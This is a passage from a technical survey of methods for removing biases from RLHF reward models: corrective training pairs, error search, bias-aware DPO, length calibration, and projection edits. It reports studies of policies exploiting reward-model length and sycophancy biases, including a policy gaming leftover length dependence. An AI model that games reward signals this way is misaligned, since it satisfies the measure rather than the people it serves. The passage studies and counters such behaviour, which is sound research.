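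In the training pairs, GPT-4o had rewritten the rejected response but not the chosen one, so a model could lower its loss by giving lower scores to text in GPT-4o's style. This shortcut is unlikely to explain much of the improvement, because both responses in the test pairs are rewrites. It could still leave the corrected models with a new bias against text that resembles GPT-4o's. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, which is mild evidence against a large effect of this kind.

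Pooling 500 corrective pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as correcting each bias separately. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, and RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9% on average. The experiments didn't include a comparison model trained for as long on ordinary pairs, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the corrective pairs.

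### Finding the biases before correcting them

Someone has to identify a bias before building pairs to counter it, and the five that Bharadwaj and colleagues chose were already well known. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose candidate biases. The model reads a prompt, two responses and which response the reward model scored higher, then describes behaviours that might explain the difference, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

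Such explanations are easy to invent, so He and colleagues tested each one on the reward model. Another language model added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passed if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it. The researchers then used DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed. On new responses, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o.

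A behaviour that raises the score may simply be a good one. To select biases, the researchers took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept only explanations that passed the test and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. For RM-Mistral-7B, an older open reward model, this gave six biases:

- padding;
- polished or prestigious wording;
- repeating the user's own context;
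- broadening the scope of the answer;
- assertive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

The last of these is a doubtful choice. An answer that gives a justified range is often better than one that doesn't, and Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models already penalize hedged answers too heavily. Training against expressed uncertainty could make that worse. The researchers' example adds "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to an answer without any basis for the figure. That answer deserves a penalty, but a network may not learn to distinguish unfounded estimates from justified ones.

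The corrective pairs resemble those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. For each bias, GPT-4o added that bias to the rejected response in 500 pairs. A separate GPT-4o call checked that only the rejected response had the bias and that the chosen one was still better in substance. This check and a length limit left 775 pairs for RM-Mistral-7B, about a quarter of the 3,000 that six biases would give. The other two reward models had 811 and 528.

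He and colleagues mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and trained a rank-16 adapter for three passes over the data. The adapter changed two of the matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. For RM-Mistral-7B, this meant training about 6.8 million weights, or 0.1% of the network.

The researchers also trained each reward model on ordinary pairs alone, a comparison the earlier study lacked. The table gives accuracy in per cent. RewardHackBench contains wrong or poor answers written to exploit reward models, and JudgeBench is a general test of judging ability.

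| Reward model | Extra training | RewardHackBench | Its sycophancy part | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Mixed with corrective pairs | 77.8 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 77.6 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Mixed with corrective pairs | 78.7 | 78.6 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
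| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Mixed with corrective pairs | 78.0 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The two older models probably gained because the added Skywork data was better than their original training data. On JudgeBiasBench, the corrective pairs produced most of the improvement in the older models. The newer Skywork model's gains were about one point, too small to conclude much from a single training run.

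The effect of the corrective pairs is clearer in the sycophancy results. Extra training on ordinary pairs alone lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points in all three models, so a second round of training can worsen a bias if the data includes nothing to counter it. With corrective pairs in the mixture, the two older models ended with slightly higher accuracy than they started with.

### Training on a reward model's own errors

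A method called REFORM does without descriptions of the bias. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search directly for responses that a reward model scores wrongly. To find a bad response with a high score, they first train a policy π⁻ on preference data with the labels swapped, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step the search considers the five tokens that π⁻ finds most likely and adds the one that maximizes

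r(x, text so far plus the token) + α log π⁻(token | x, text so far),

where α sets how strongly the search favours fluent text. A mirror-image search, with a policy trained on the correct labels, looks for good responses with low scores. The reward model has to score unfinished text at every step, which it did not learn to do, but the search needs only a rough guide.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. The reward model scores two replies that describe methods of attack at 3.28 and 2.08, and a refusal full of odd capitals and misspellings at −1.21. Correcting this error makes sense for a safety filter, though the refusal is unlike anything an ordinary policy would write.

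Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, and kept the variants that reversed its ranking. They added these variants to the training data, which grew by about 10%, and trained a new reward model on all of it. REFORM is therefore mainly a retraining method, although they often describe it as fine-tuning.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested whether accuracy held up when a good response became wordier, contained capitalized or misspelled harmful words, or repeated harmful phrases. The new models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary ones, and less than models trained with RRM, which used about seven times as much data. Capitalization was a slight exception. In the version for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they reported an average improvement of 35% to 45% across reward models built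 on Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B. Only the wordiness test concerns length bias, and the method finds errors without identifying their cause, so it cannot show that any particular bias is gone.

The paper also contains a warning about actual fine-tuning. On PKU Beavertails, a preference dataset about safety, the researchers trained the finished reward model further on the newly found errors alone:

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified pairs (%) |
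|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.75 |
| Retrained on all the data | 67.01 |
| Fine-tuned on the errors only | 51.51 |
| The same, with a penalty for changing h | 52.32 |

The drop after retraining is within the sampling error of a test with 512 pairs. But fine-tuning on the errors alone left the model's accuracy close to chance, and a penalty that kept its internal vector h near the original barely helped.

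The lack of ordinary pairs may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used only corrective pairs for length, vagueness and sycophancy, and their models kept their RewardBench accuracy. They used at most 1,000 pairs, compared with up to about 7,400 here. Their pairs were fluent rewrites, whereas the search here selected text that contradicted the reward model's existing scores. Adapter size may also matter. Pathmanathan and Huang report using rank 1024 to train their reward models, and at that rank an adapter for a 4096 × 4096 layer has half as many weights as the layer itself. No experiment has separated these explanations, so it is worth taking two easy precautions, mixing in ordinary pairs and checking accuracy after a few hundred steps.

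### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Few experiments use adapters to debias an explicit reward model. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor He and colleagues trained the full network on the same pairs, varied the adapter's rank, or tried an adapter at partial strength. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attaches a small trained correction to a frozen reward model, but the correction acts on internal features rather than weights.

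The most direct comparison comes from DPO, and so concerns the implicit reward inside a policy. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a bias term to the DPO loss:

−log σ(u + θ(δ⁺ − δ⁻)).

Here u is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, δ is 1 if a response has the unwanted attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is a learned number that measures how much annotators favour the attribute. When θ = 0, this is ordinary DPO. The θ term serves the same purpose as the small expert that Shen and colleagues trained to absorb length, but it uses a single number instead of a network.

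The votes don't determine how much of the preference for an attribute is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding a constant c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from the bias term θ leaves all predicted votes unchanged. In practice, the split depends on where training starts. Because θ starts at zero and the policy starts equal to the reference, the policy tends to keep the reference's rate of the attribute, and anyone who thinks that rate is wrong has to choose another.

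For their test, the researchers ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators favoured women's names and names associated with Black Americans, with average odds of about 2.7 to 1 for each. The reference policy used each group of names about half the time. The researchers then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and with BA-DPO, once in full and twice with a rank-32 adapter. The table gives the probability of a name from the favoured group.

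| Training | Learning rate | Women's names: DPO | Women's names: BA-DPO | Black-associated names: DPO | Black-associated names: BA-DPO | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.964 | 0.545 | 0.992 | 0.616 | 90% and 79% |
| Adapter | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.952 | 0.529 | 0.988 | 0.592 | 93% and 84% |
| Adapter | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.996 | 0.637 | 0.998 | 0.734 | 72% and 55% |

With an adapter at the lower learning rate, DPO amplified the bias and BA-DPO removed it, as in full fine-tuning. A low-rank update was therefore enough to amplify or remove the bias, so training with an adapter doesn't protect against picking one up. At the higher rate, BA-DPO removed considerably less of the bias. Each adapter result comes from a single run, but full fine-tuning varied by only a few points across three runs, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

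Ferrara and colleagues attribute the weaker removal to timing. θ reached almost the same value at both learning rates (0.68 and 0.67), but the adapter trained at the higher rate had absorbed part of the bias before θ grew large enough to account for it. This problem is specific to a loss with two parts that can each account for the same votes. A second round of training on corrective pairs has no θ, and a high learning rate there might cause overcorrection instead. BA-DPO also keeps a bias from entering the policy during training, while the other methods here repair a model that already has one.

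The researchers trained all the larger models with adapters, at the lower rate. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, BA-DPO removed 90% to 95% of the planted shifts. On votes from real annotators, it removed about half of the length that DPO had added. The researchers did not run full fine-tuning at that size, so the evidence that the two kinds of training match comes only from the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

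## Correcting the score after it is computed

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged, estimate the bias in each score and subtract it. The developer can adjust or drop this correction at any time.

### A fixed price per token

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α · length(y),

where α is a constant. In the earlier two-answer example, the score is quality plus 0.005 per token, so the right constant is 0.005. The table also shows what happens with a constant twice as large, and adds a third answer, C, which is as long as B but better than A.

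| Answer | Quality | Tokens | Original score | Corrected, α = 0.005 | Corrected, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 300 | 2.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| C | 1.4 | 300 | 2.9 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

With the right constant, the corrected score equals quality. The larger constant overcorrects, leaving a bias of −0.005 per token, so A scores higher than C, the better answer. Comparing only A and B would not reveal the mistake, because A scores higher than B with either constant. But A's lead over B grows from 0.4 to 1.4, and a policy trained on the scores will respond to the difference.

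In practice nobody knows the right constant. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried a commonly used value, 0.001 per character, on many reward models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. It usually helped, but it had no effect on some models because their scores cover a much wider range. The effect also depends on the data, since a response that is 600 characters longer than another loses an extra 0.6 points, and such differences in length are more common in some datasets than in others.

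### Estimating the length term from the scores

Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the length term separately for each reward model. They assume that a score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length and changes gradually with it. For each response in a batch, their simpler method averages the scores of all responses of similar length and subtracts that average from the response's own score.

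The next table applies this to six responses whose scores again include 0.005 per token. The local average covers responses within 50 tokens.

| Tokens | Quality | Score | Local average | Score minus average | Fitted line | Score minus line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 120 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
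| 280 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 320 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Before the correction, every long response outscored every short one. Subtracting the local average puts the good 80-token response above the poor 280-token one. Some corrected scores are still off by 0.1 because the length term varies within each window. Fitting a straight line to the scores removes this error. The last column equals quality minus 0.7, which doesn't affect comparisons because the offset is the same for every response.

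The full method, locally weighted regression, fits a separate line around each length. It uses only the nearest part of the data (a third in the larger experiments) and gives each response the weight

(1 − (d/D)³)³,

where d is its distance in length from the point of interest and D is the distance to the farthest response included. The value of the line at that point is the estimated length term. The method then reduces the weight of responses whose scores are far from the estimates and fits the lines again, three times in all. The result is a smooth curve, so the price of a token can differ between short and long answers. Correcting 300,000 scores took about 30 seconds on one processor.

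### When quality depends on length

The method is valid only if responses of every length have the same true quality on average. In the example, the short and the long responses both have an average quality of 0.7. If each long response were 0.4 better, the long responses' scores and the local average would both rise by 0.4, leaving the corrected scores unchanged. The method would remove a real advantage along with the bias. If longer responses were worse on average, it would give them undeserved credit.

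Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for some prompts, such as requests for a concise answer. They let the developer multiply the estimated length term by a constant γ before subtracting it. To choose γ well, the developer needs to know how much of the length term is bias.

Labels showing which answers are correct can help separate length bias from real differences in quality. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on maths problems, rewarding it with the output of a network that predicts whether a solution is correct. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those at the length limit. Accuracy also fell, from 0.92 to 0.14, so a large part of the drop in score was justified. But among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, length and score still had a correlation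 of −0.43. They therefore estimated the length term within correct and within incorrect solutions, using a sample of 512. This preserves the gap between right and wrong answers, but open-ended questions rarely come with such labels.

Some dependence on length remained, and the policy exploited it. In four runs that used the score directly as the reward, average response length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34% as the correction went from none to the strongest. Accuracy on held-out problems rose and then fell in all four runs. When Li and colleagues instead used a threshold to turn the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward, length stayed within 13% of its starting value, because a response already above the threshold gains nothing from a higher score.

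Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, show that a correction can make a score less accurate overall when the attribute it removes is informative. They took a model that scores how relevant a sentence is to a question, and subtracted the part of its score that surface features, such as shared words, could predict. On one dataset, the probability that a relevant sentence outscored an irrelevant one rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in cases where those features were misleading, but fell from 0.93 to 0.84 over the whole dataset. Shared words often indicate relevance, so removing their influence also removed useful information.

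### How well calibration works

Huang and colleagues' calibration raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models when it combined regression with a fixed penalty, and by about 2.9 points with regression alone. The few models that got worse lost only about a point. However, the shorter response is the correct one in 60% of RewardBench comparisons, and the average gain was largest at γ = 1.4, which removes more than the whole estimated length term. Part of the improvement may therefore come from matching the benchmark's skew toward short answers.

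The researchers also used eight reward models with strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their answers to 805 instructions. Calibration brought the rankings closer to human votes in Chatbot Arena, and one calibrated reward model reached a rank correlation of 0.95 with those votes. Calibration also made the win rates depend less on whether a language model had been told to be brief or detailed.

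To measure the effect on policies, Huang and colleagues scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. In four combinations of policy and reward model, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and made answers 15% to 24% shorter. The fixed penalty achieved much of this improvement. In one combination, the win rate was 41.0% without correction, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with calibration.

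An independent test gave less favourable results. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied both corrections to two reward models and measured their accuracy on RM-Bench. The right response in that benchmark is more elaborate than the wrong one in easy comparisons and plainer in hard ones.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
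|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| | Calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| | Calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

Calibration made GRM almost equally accurate on easy and hard comparisons. But it overcorrected FsfairX, turning a 39-point gap in favour of elaborate answers into a 20-point gap in favour of plain ones. The overall accuracy did not change, so it does not reveal this reversal. After DPO, the fixed penalty gave higher length-controlled win rates than calibration in all four combinations that Shinoda and colleagues tried, so calibration, though more complex, is not clearly better for training policies.

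One possible reason for the overcorrection is that the regression pools responses to all prompts, so the fitted curve also includes differences between prompts, as a pooled correlation does. A re-evaluation under best-of-N found a similar problem, which is covered in the discussion of how removed biases return.

### Length terms in group comparisons

Correcting one response's score can change how training treats the others when a policy is trained with GRPO, which compares each score with the average for a group of responses. Suppose three responses have scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.8, so training makes the second response more likely. If a length correction then adds 0.6 to the third response because it is short, the average becomes 1.0, and training makes the second response less likely although its own score has not changed.

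Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this kind of reversal happens. They tested a method from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) that multiplies each score by a factor based on the response's length relative to its group. With finely graded scores, the method reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of responses, but for only 0.3% when the researchers converted the same scores to yes-or-no rewards. Finely graded scores are more vulnerable because quality differences within a group are often small.

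Their alternative compares the responses in a group on quality alone, then adds a bonus only for shorter responses that are already above average. With answers about 30% shorter than without length control, it kept 98% to 102% of the quality gained from reinforcement learning. The multiplicative method and the one NVIDIA used for its released model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) kept 68% to 76%. The multiplicative method had done better in its own paper, where it raised one model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in length.

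Even a penalty that controls length can change other behaviour. The discussion of how removing one bias affects others includes a GRPO experiment in which this happened.

### A bias tied to the prompt

Prompt Bias Calibration (PBC) addresses a preference for certain response formats. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same if a reward model adds a constant to all the scores for a prompt. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model may associate this constant with the response format that the prompt usually gets. If training prompts that ask for technical articles get high scores, the model may favour technical articles for any prompt. In one example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scores a technical article above an advertisement.

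PBC adds a second linear head that reads the last token of the prompt and predicts the average score of its responses, C(x). During reward model training, it adds the term

η [(r(x, y⁺) − C(x))² + (r(x, y⁻) − C(x))²]

to the usual loss, where η sets its weight. Reinforcement learning then uses r(x, y) − C(x). The method is therefore only partly a correction after the fact, because someone has to train the reward model with the additional head.

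With PBC, the advertisement scores higher than the article. This new ranking must come from the additional training term, because subtracting C(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt, cannot change their order. Lamparth and colleagues note that such a shift also leaves the optimal policy under a KL penalty unchanged. The subtraction can at most make PPO more stable.

PBC can be combined with ODIN, which uses separate heads for quality and length. ODIN has a weakness in that it measures the correlation between score and length across responses to different prompts. LPBC, a closer combination of the two methods, addresses this by first subtracting the predicted average for each prompt. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B policies after PPO and the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench's Chat category.

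| Reward model | MMLU (knowledge, %) | DROP (reading, %) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | Reward model accuracy on Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.8 | 29.5 | 3.09 | 89.7 |
| ODIN | 42.3 | 29.8 | 3.12 | 85.2 |
| PBC | 43.8 | 31.6 | 2.98 | 74.0 |
| ODIN + PBC | 45.6 | 32.0 | 3.21 | 89.1 |
| LPBC | 45.9 | 31.6 | 3.67 | 88.2 |

The combinations did better than either method alone on MMLU and MT-Bench. PBC alone lowered the reward model's accuracy on Chat by almost 16 points, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the additional terms reduce accuracy.

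### Countable attributes and sycophancy

Subtracting a fitted bias works best for attributes that a program can count. Huang and colleagues also calibrated for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, which raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.9 points on average. Correcting for these and length together raised it by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because the attributes overlap.

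Even a countable attribute, such as length, can be the wrong one to correct. Weon and Kang tested an older reward model on correct and faulty programs, with and without explanatory comments. Adding comments raised the score by 0.08 for correct programs and 0.15 for faulty ones. Correcting for length alone enlarged these increases to 0.62 and 0.68. Descriptive comments raised the score but a bare comment line lowered it, and a single length term cannot represent both effects. Correcting for several format features at once brought the increases close to zero but made the bias worse for another style of comment.

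Sycophancy suits this approach badly because no simple count measures it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from responses that agree with the user, just large enough to stop optimization from making agreement more common. For a single prompt, and if each response either agrees or doesn't, the penalty is

β log(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over the others. No penalty is needed if m₁ is not larger than m₀. If every agreeing response scores 0.3 higher than every other response, and scores are otherwise equal, the penalty is 0.3.

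The formula is simple, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect explicit or implied agreement and to tell whether the user is wrong. Even a perfect detector would only keep sycophancy at the reference policy's level, which may already be too high.

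## Editing the reward model's internal representations

A developer with access to the network can also look for an attribute in its internal representations, even one that a program can't count. If making a response longer always shifts the internal vector h in roughly the same direction, removing that direction from h removes the effect of length on the reward head's score, r = w · h. This requires some labelled examples but no further training of the reward model.

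The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. Edits to reward models based on this idea work fairly well for length and hedging biases but poorly for sycophancy.

### Finding a direction and removing it

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. For length, one averages h over a group of long responses and over a group of short ones, then subtracts:

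d = (mean h of the long responses) − (mean h of the short responses), p = d/‖d‖.

Dividing by the norm ‖d‖ makes p a unit vector. Differences between individual responses tend to cancel in the averages, so d mostly contains what separates the two groups. The number p · h measures how far a response lies along this direction, and

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

removes that component entirely when α = 1. This operation is a null-space projection. Inserting h′ into the reward head gives

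w · h′ = w · h − α (p · h)(w · p) = [w − α (w · p) p] · h.

Editing every h is therefore equivalent to editing w once, so a developer can save the new w and score responses without extra computation. The new head's weight along p is (1 − α)(w · p), which is zero when α = 1, whether the model favoured long or short answers. Half the weight remains when α = 0.5, and the preference reverses when α is above 1.

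For example, suppose h has only two entries and w = (1, 0.5). A poor answer and a good answer each come in a short and a padded version.

| Answer | h | Original score | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, short | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Good, short | (4, 1) | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Poor, padded | (5, 5) | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Good, padded | (7, 5) | 9.5 | 1.3 |

Padding adds (3, 4) to both vectors. The norm of (3, 4) is 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8) and w · p = 1. With α = 1, the new head is (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). The padded poor answer used to beat the short good one by 3 points, and now it loses by 0.8.

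The edit also reduced the gap between good and poor answers of the same length from 2.0 to 0.8. Those answers differ by (2, 0), which is not perpendicular to p, so the projection removed some of the quality signal along with length. If good and poor answers had differed only along p, the projection would have removed the whole gap. In a real network, padding shifts each vector somewhat differently, and the projection removes only the average shift.

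### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein and colleagues applied this projection to the five reward models whose biases they had measured. They computed a length direction by comparing padded versions of their correct maths solutions with the shorter originals. Both groups reach the right answer, so correctness should contribute little to the direction.

For best-of-N on ordinary prompts, the researchers computed new directions from 64 responses that a small Llama model wrote to each of 293 prompts. For each prompt, they compared the two longest responses with the two shortest. They tested these directions on 512 other prompts, again with 64 responses each. This comparison isolates length less well, because the longest responses to a prompt may also be the most complete.

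Each arrow in the table runs from the value before the edit to the value after it. Accuracy lost to padding is in percentage points, and a negative number means that padding raised accuracy. The length-controlled win rate compares the responses that the edited model picked with those the original picked, so 50% means no improvement. RewardBench 2 is a newer version of RewardBench.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to padding | Within-prompt correlation | Length-controlled win rate (%) | RewardBench 2 accuracy (%) |
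|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −34.2 → −0.8 | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4 | 26.4 → 24.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 11.8 → 3.0 | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13.9 → 3.1 | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 25.0 → 6.4 | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 → 5.5 | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5 | 89.4 → 89.5 |

The same procedure reduced DeBERTa's preference for long solutions and the newer models' penalty on them, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. In best-of-N, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. After adjustment for length, four of the five edited models picked better responses, but the improvements were modest, with win rates 1.5 to 4.4 points above 50%. The edited AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks lost more often than they won.

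Average best-of-N accuracy on maths problems, which can be scored without a judge, rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models each changed by 0.2 points or less.

The length direction from maths also worked on the varied prompts in RewardBench 2, at least for DeBERTa. Its correlation between score and length, pooled over all responses, fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For the newer models, the pooled correlation was already positive, between 0.27 and 0.47, and the edit raised it slightly. Fein and colleagues see this increase as the intended repair of an overcorrection. But whether the edit helped these models depends on which test one trusts, because by the pooled measure alone it made them more biased towards length.

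The projection succeeded most clearly on hedging. Before it, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterward, the loss was within 4 points of zero for every model. The models also kept some useful sensitivity to hedging. When a model ranked the plain answers correctly, it still scored the direct version of the correct answer higher in 56% to 77% of cases. When it ranked them wrongly, it scored the hedged version higher in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Apparently, the general penalty for hedging lay along one direction, and the information that distinguishes justified from unjustified confidence lay partly outside it.

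Removing the whole direction can worsen calibration. With explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence, full removal raised the correlation between the top-scoring label and the model's own success from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been better calibrated before the edit. A half-strength edit left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35.

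### Whether the accuracy loss is acceptable

Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. Fein and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to decide whether this drop matters. The test assumes that the edited model is worse by at least a chosen margin, and the edit passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. An ordinary significance test, which checks for any change in accuracy, can miss a real loss when there is too little data. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the edit passed on mean accuracy (p < 0.001).

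The researchers chose 5 points because roughly that gap separates the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. This standard is loose, since an edit could move a model from first place to about fifth and still pass with enough test data. For DeBERTa the test is almost meaningless. Most questions in RewardBench 2 offer four responses, so guessing scores about 25%, and an edit that destroyed everything DeBERTa had learned would lower its score by only a point or two.

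The measured losses are more reassuring than the margin. Three of the four newer models lost less than a point. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9, more than a 1-point margin would allow, and it is also the model whose best-of-N choices got worse. A developer should probably apply a margin of about 1 point to each model separately, since an average over five models can hide a loss in one.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. In one Skywork model, the hedging edit reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the original. The smaller scale doesn't affect best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty it acts roughly like making β four times larger, so the policy will move less unless the developer adjusts β.

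### Why the same edit fails for sycophancy

Fein and colleagues built the sycophancy direction in the same way. The user's message suggested an answer, and they compared responses that gave that answer with responses that gave another. The table shows the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B on four sets of questions, as percentages. The middle column covers questions the model gets right without a suggestion, and the last column covers those it gets wrong without one.

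| Questions | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Accepts a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 75.6 → 88.7 | 96.3 → 27.6 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 50.0 → 36.2 | 82.6 → 37.2 |
| PlausibleQA (facts) | 26.5 → 23.2 | 70.1 → 27.5 |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |

On three of the sets, the edit reduced harmful agreement a little and helpful agreement a lot, and on the maths questions it made both worse. The best result for harmful agreement came from Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, where it fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but helpful agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

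Part of the reason is that the contrast separates agreement from disagreement whether or not the user is right, so removing the resulting direction removes the reward for agreeing with correct users as well as incorrect ones. On questions the reward model gets wrong on its own, that reward may be the only reason the user's correct answer scores highest. An ideal correction would reduce the reward for agreement only when the reward model has good grounds for another answer. A fixed change to w cannot make this distinction unless h already represents the two cases differently.

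The final layer does not seem to represent agreement with a wrong user very differently from agreement with a right one. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. Given a random example of each, it ranked them in the right order between 49% and 77% of the time, depending on the reward model, where 50% is guessing. For padded and unpadded solutions, the range was 84% to 100%.

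Results from ordinary language models are more encouraging. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed difference-of-means directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement. These were almost the same in early layers, began to separate around layer 10, and were nearly at right angles by layer 25. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) changed a language model's activations along one direction and found that sycophantic agreement fell steeply while agreement with correct hard facts stayed above 70%. That direction overlapped about equally with both kinds of agreement, so geometry alone does not explain why the change affected them differently. Language models may therefore represent a distinction between sycophantic and genuine agreement that is mostly lost in a reward model's last layer, or that appears only with better-chosen examples.

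### A penalty from a sycophancy probe

An earlier method labelled its examples with this problem in mind. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, on activations from a middle layer of the reward model. The probe gives a sycophancy score S, and the corrected reward is

r − λS.

The researchers used about 400 examples from four sources. One source was survey questions about opinions. The sycophantic answer to these always agrees with the user, so a probe trained on them alone would flag all agreement. The researchers therefore added questions in which the user says whether a film review is positive or negative. An answer to these counts as sycophantic only if it repeats the user's wrong statement. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

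Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that, across 32 responses to the same prompt, the spread of λS was three quarters of the spread of the original reward. This keeps the original reward dominant but doesn't account for the size of the bias. A projection removes the score's dependence on p, whereas a penalty can leave some of the bias in place or overcorrect and reward responses for avoiding agreement.

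They tested the method with best-of-N on comments about 300 poems. The user said that they liked the poem, disliked it, or gave no opinion. They measured how much more often the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. When they picked comments using the original scores from the reward model UltraRM, this gap grew as N rose to 32, but with the penalty it shrank. For another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap shrank even without the penalty, but faster with it.

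A poem's quality is a matter of opinion, so the test cannot show whether the corrected reward still favours agreement with a user who is right. The probe's training data also included comments on other poems, with neutral comments labelled non-sycophantic, so part of the effect may be a preference for neutral comments. The paper does not measure how the penalty affects preference accuracy.

### Editing the reward head directly

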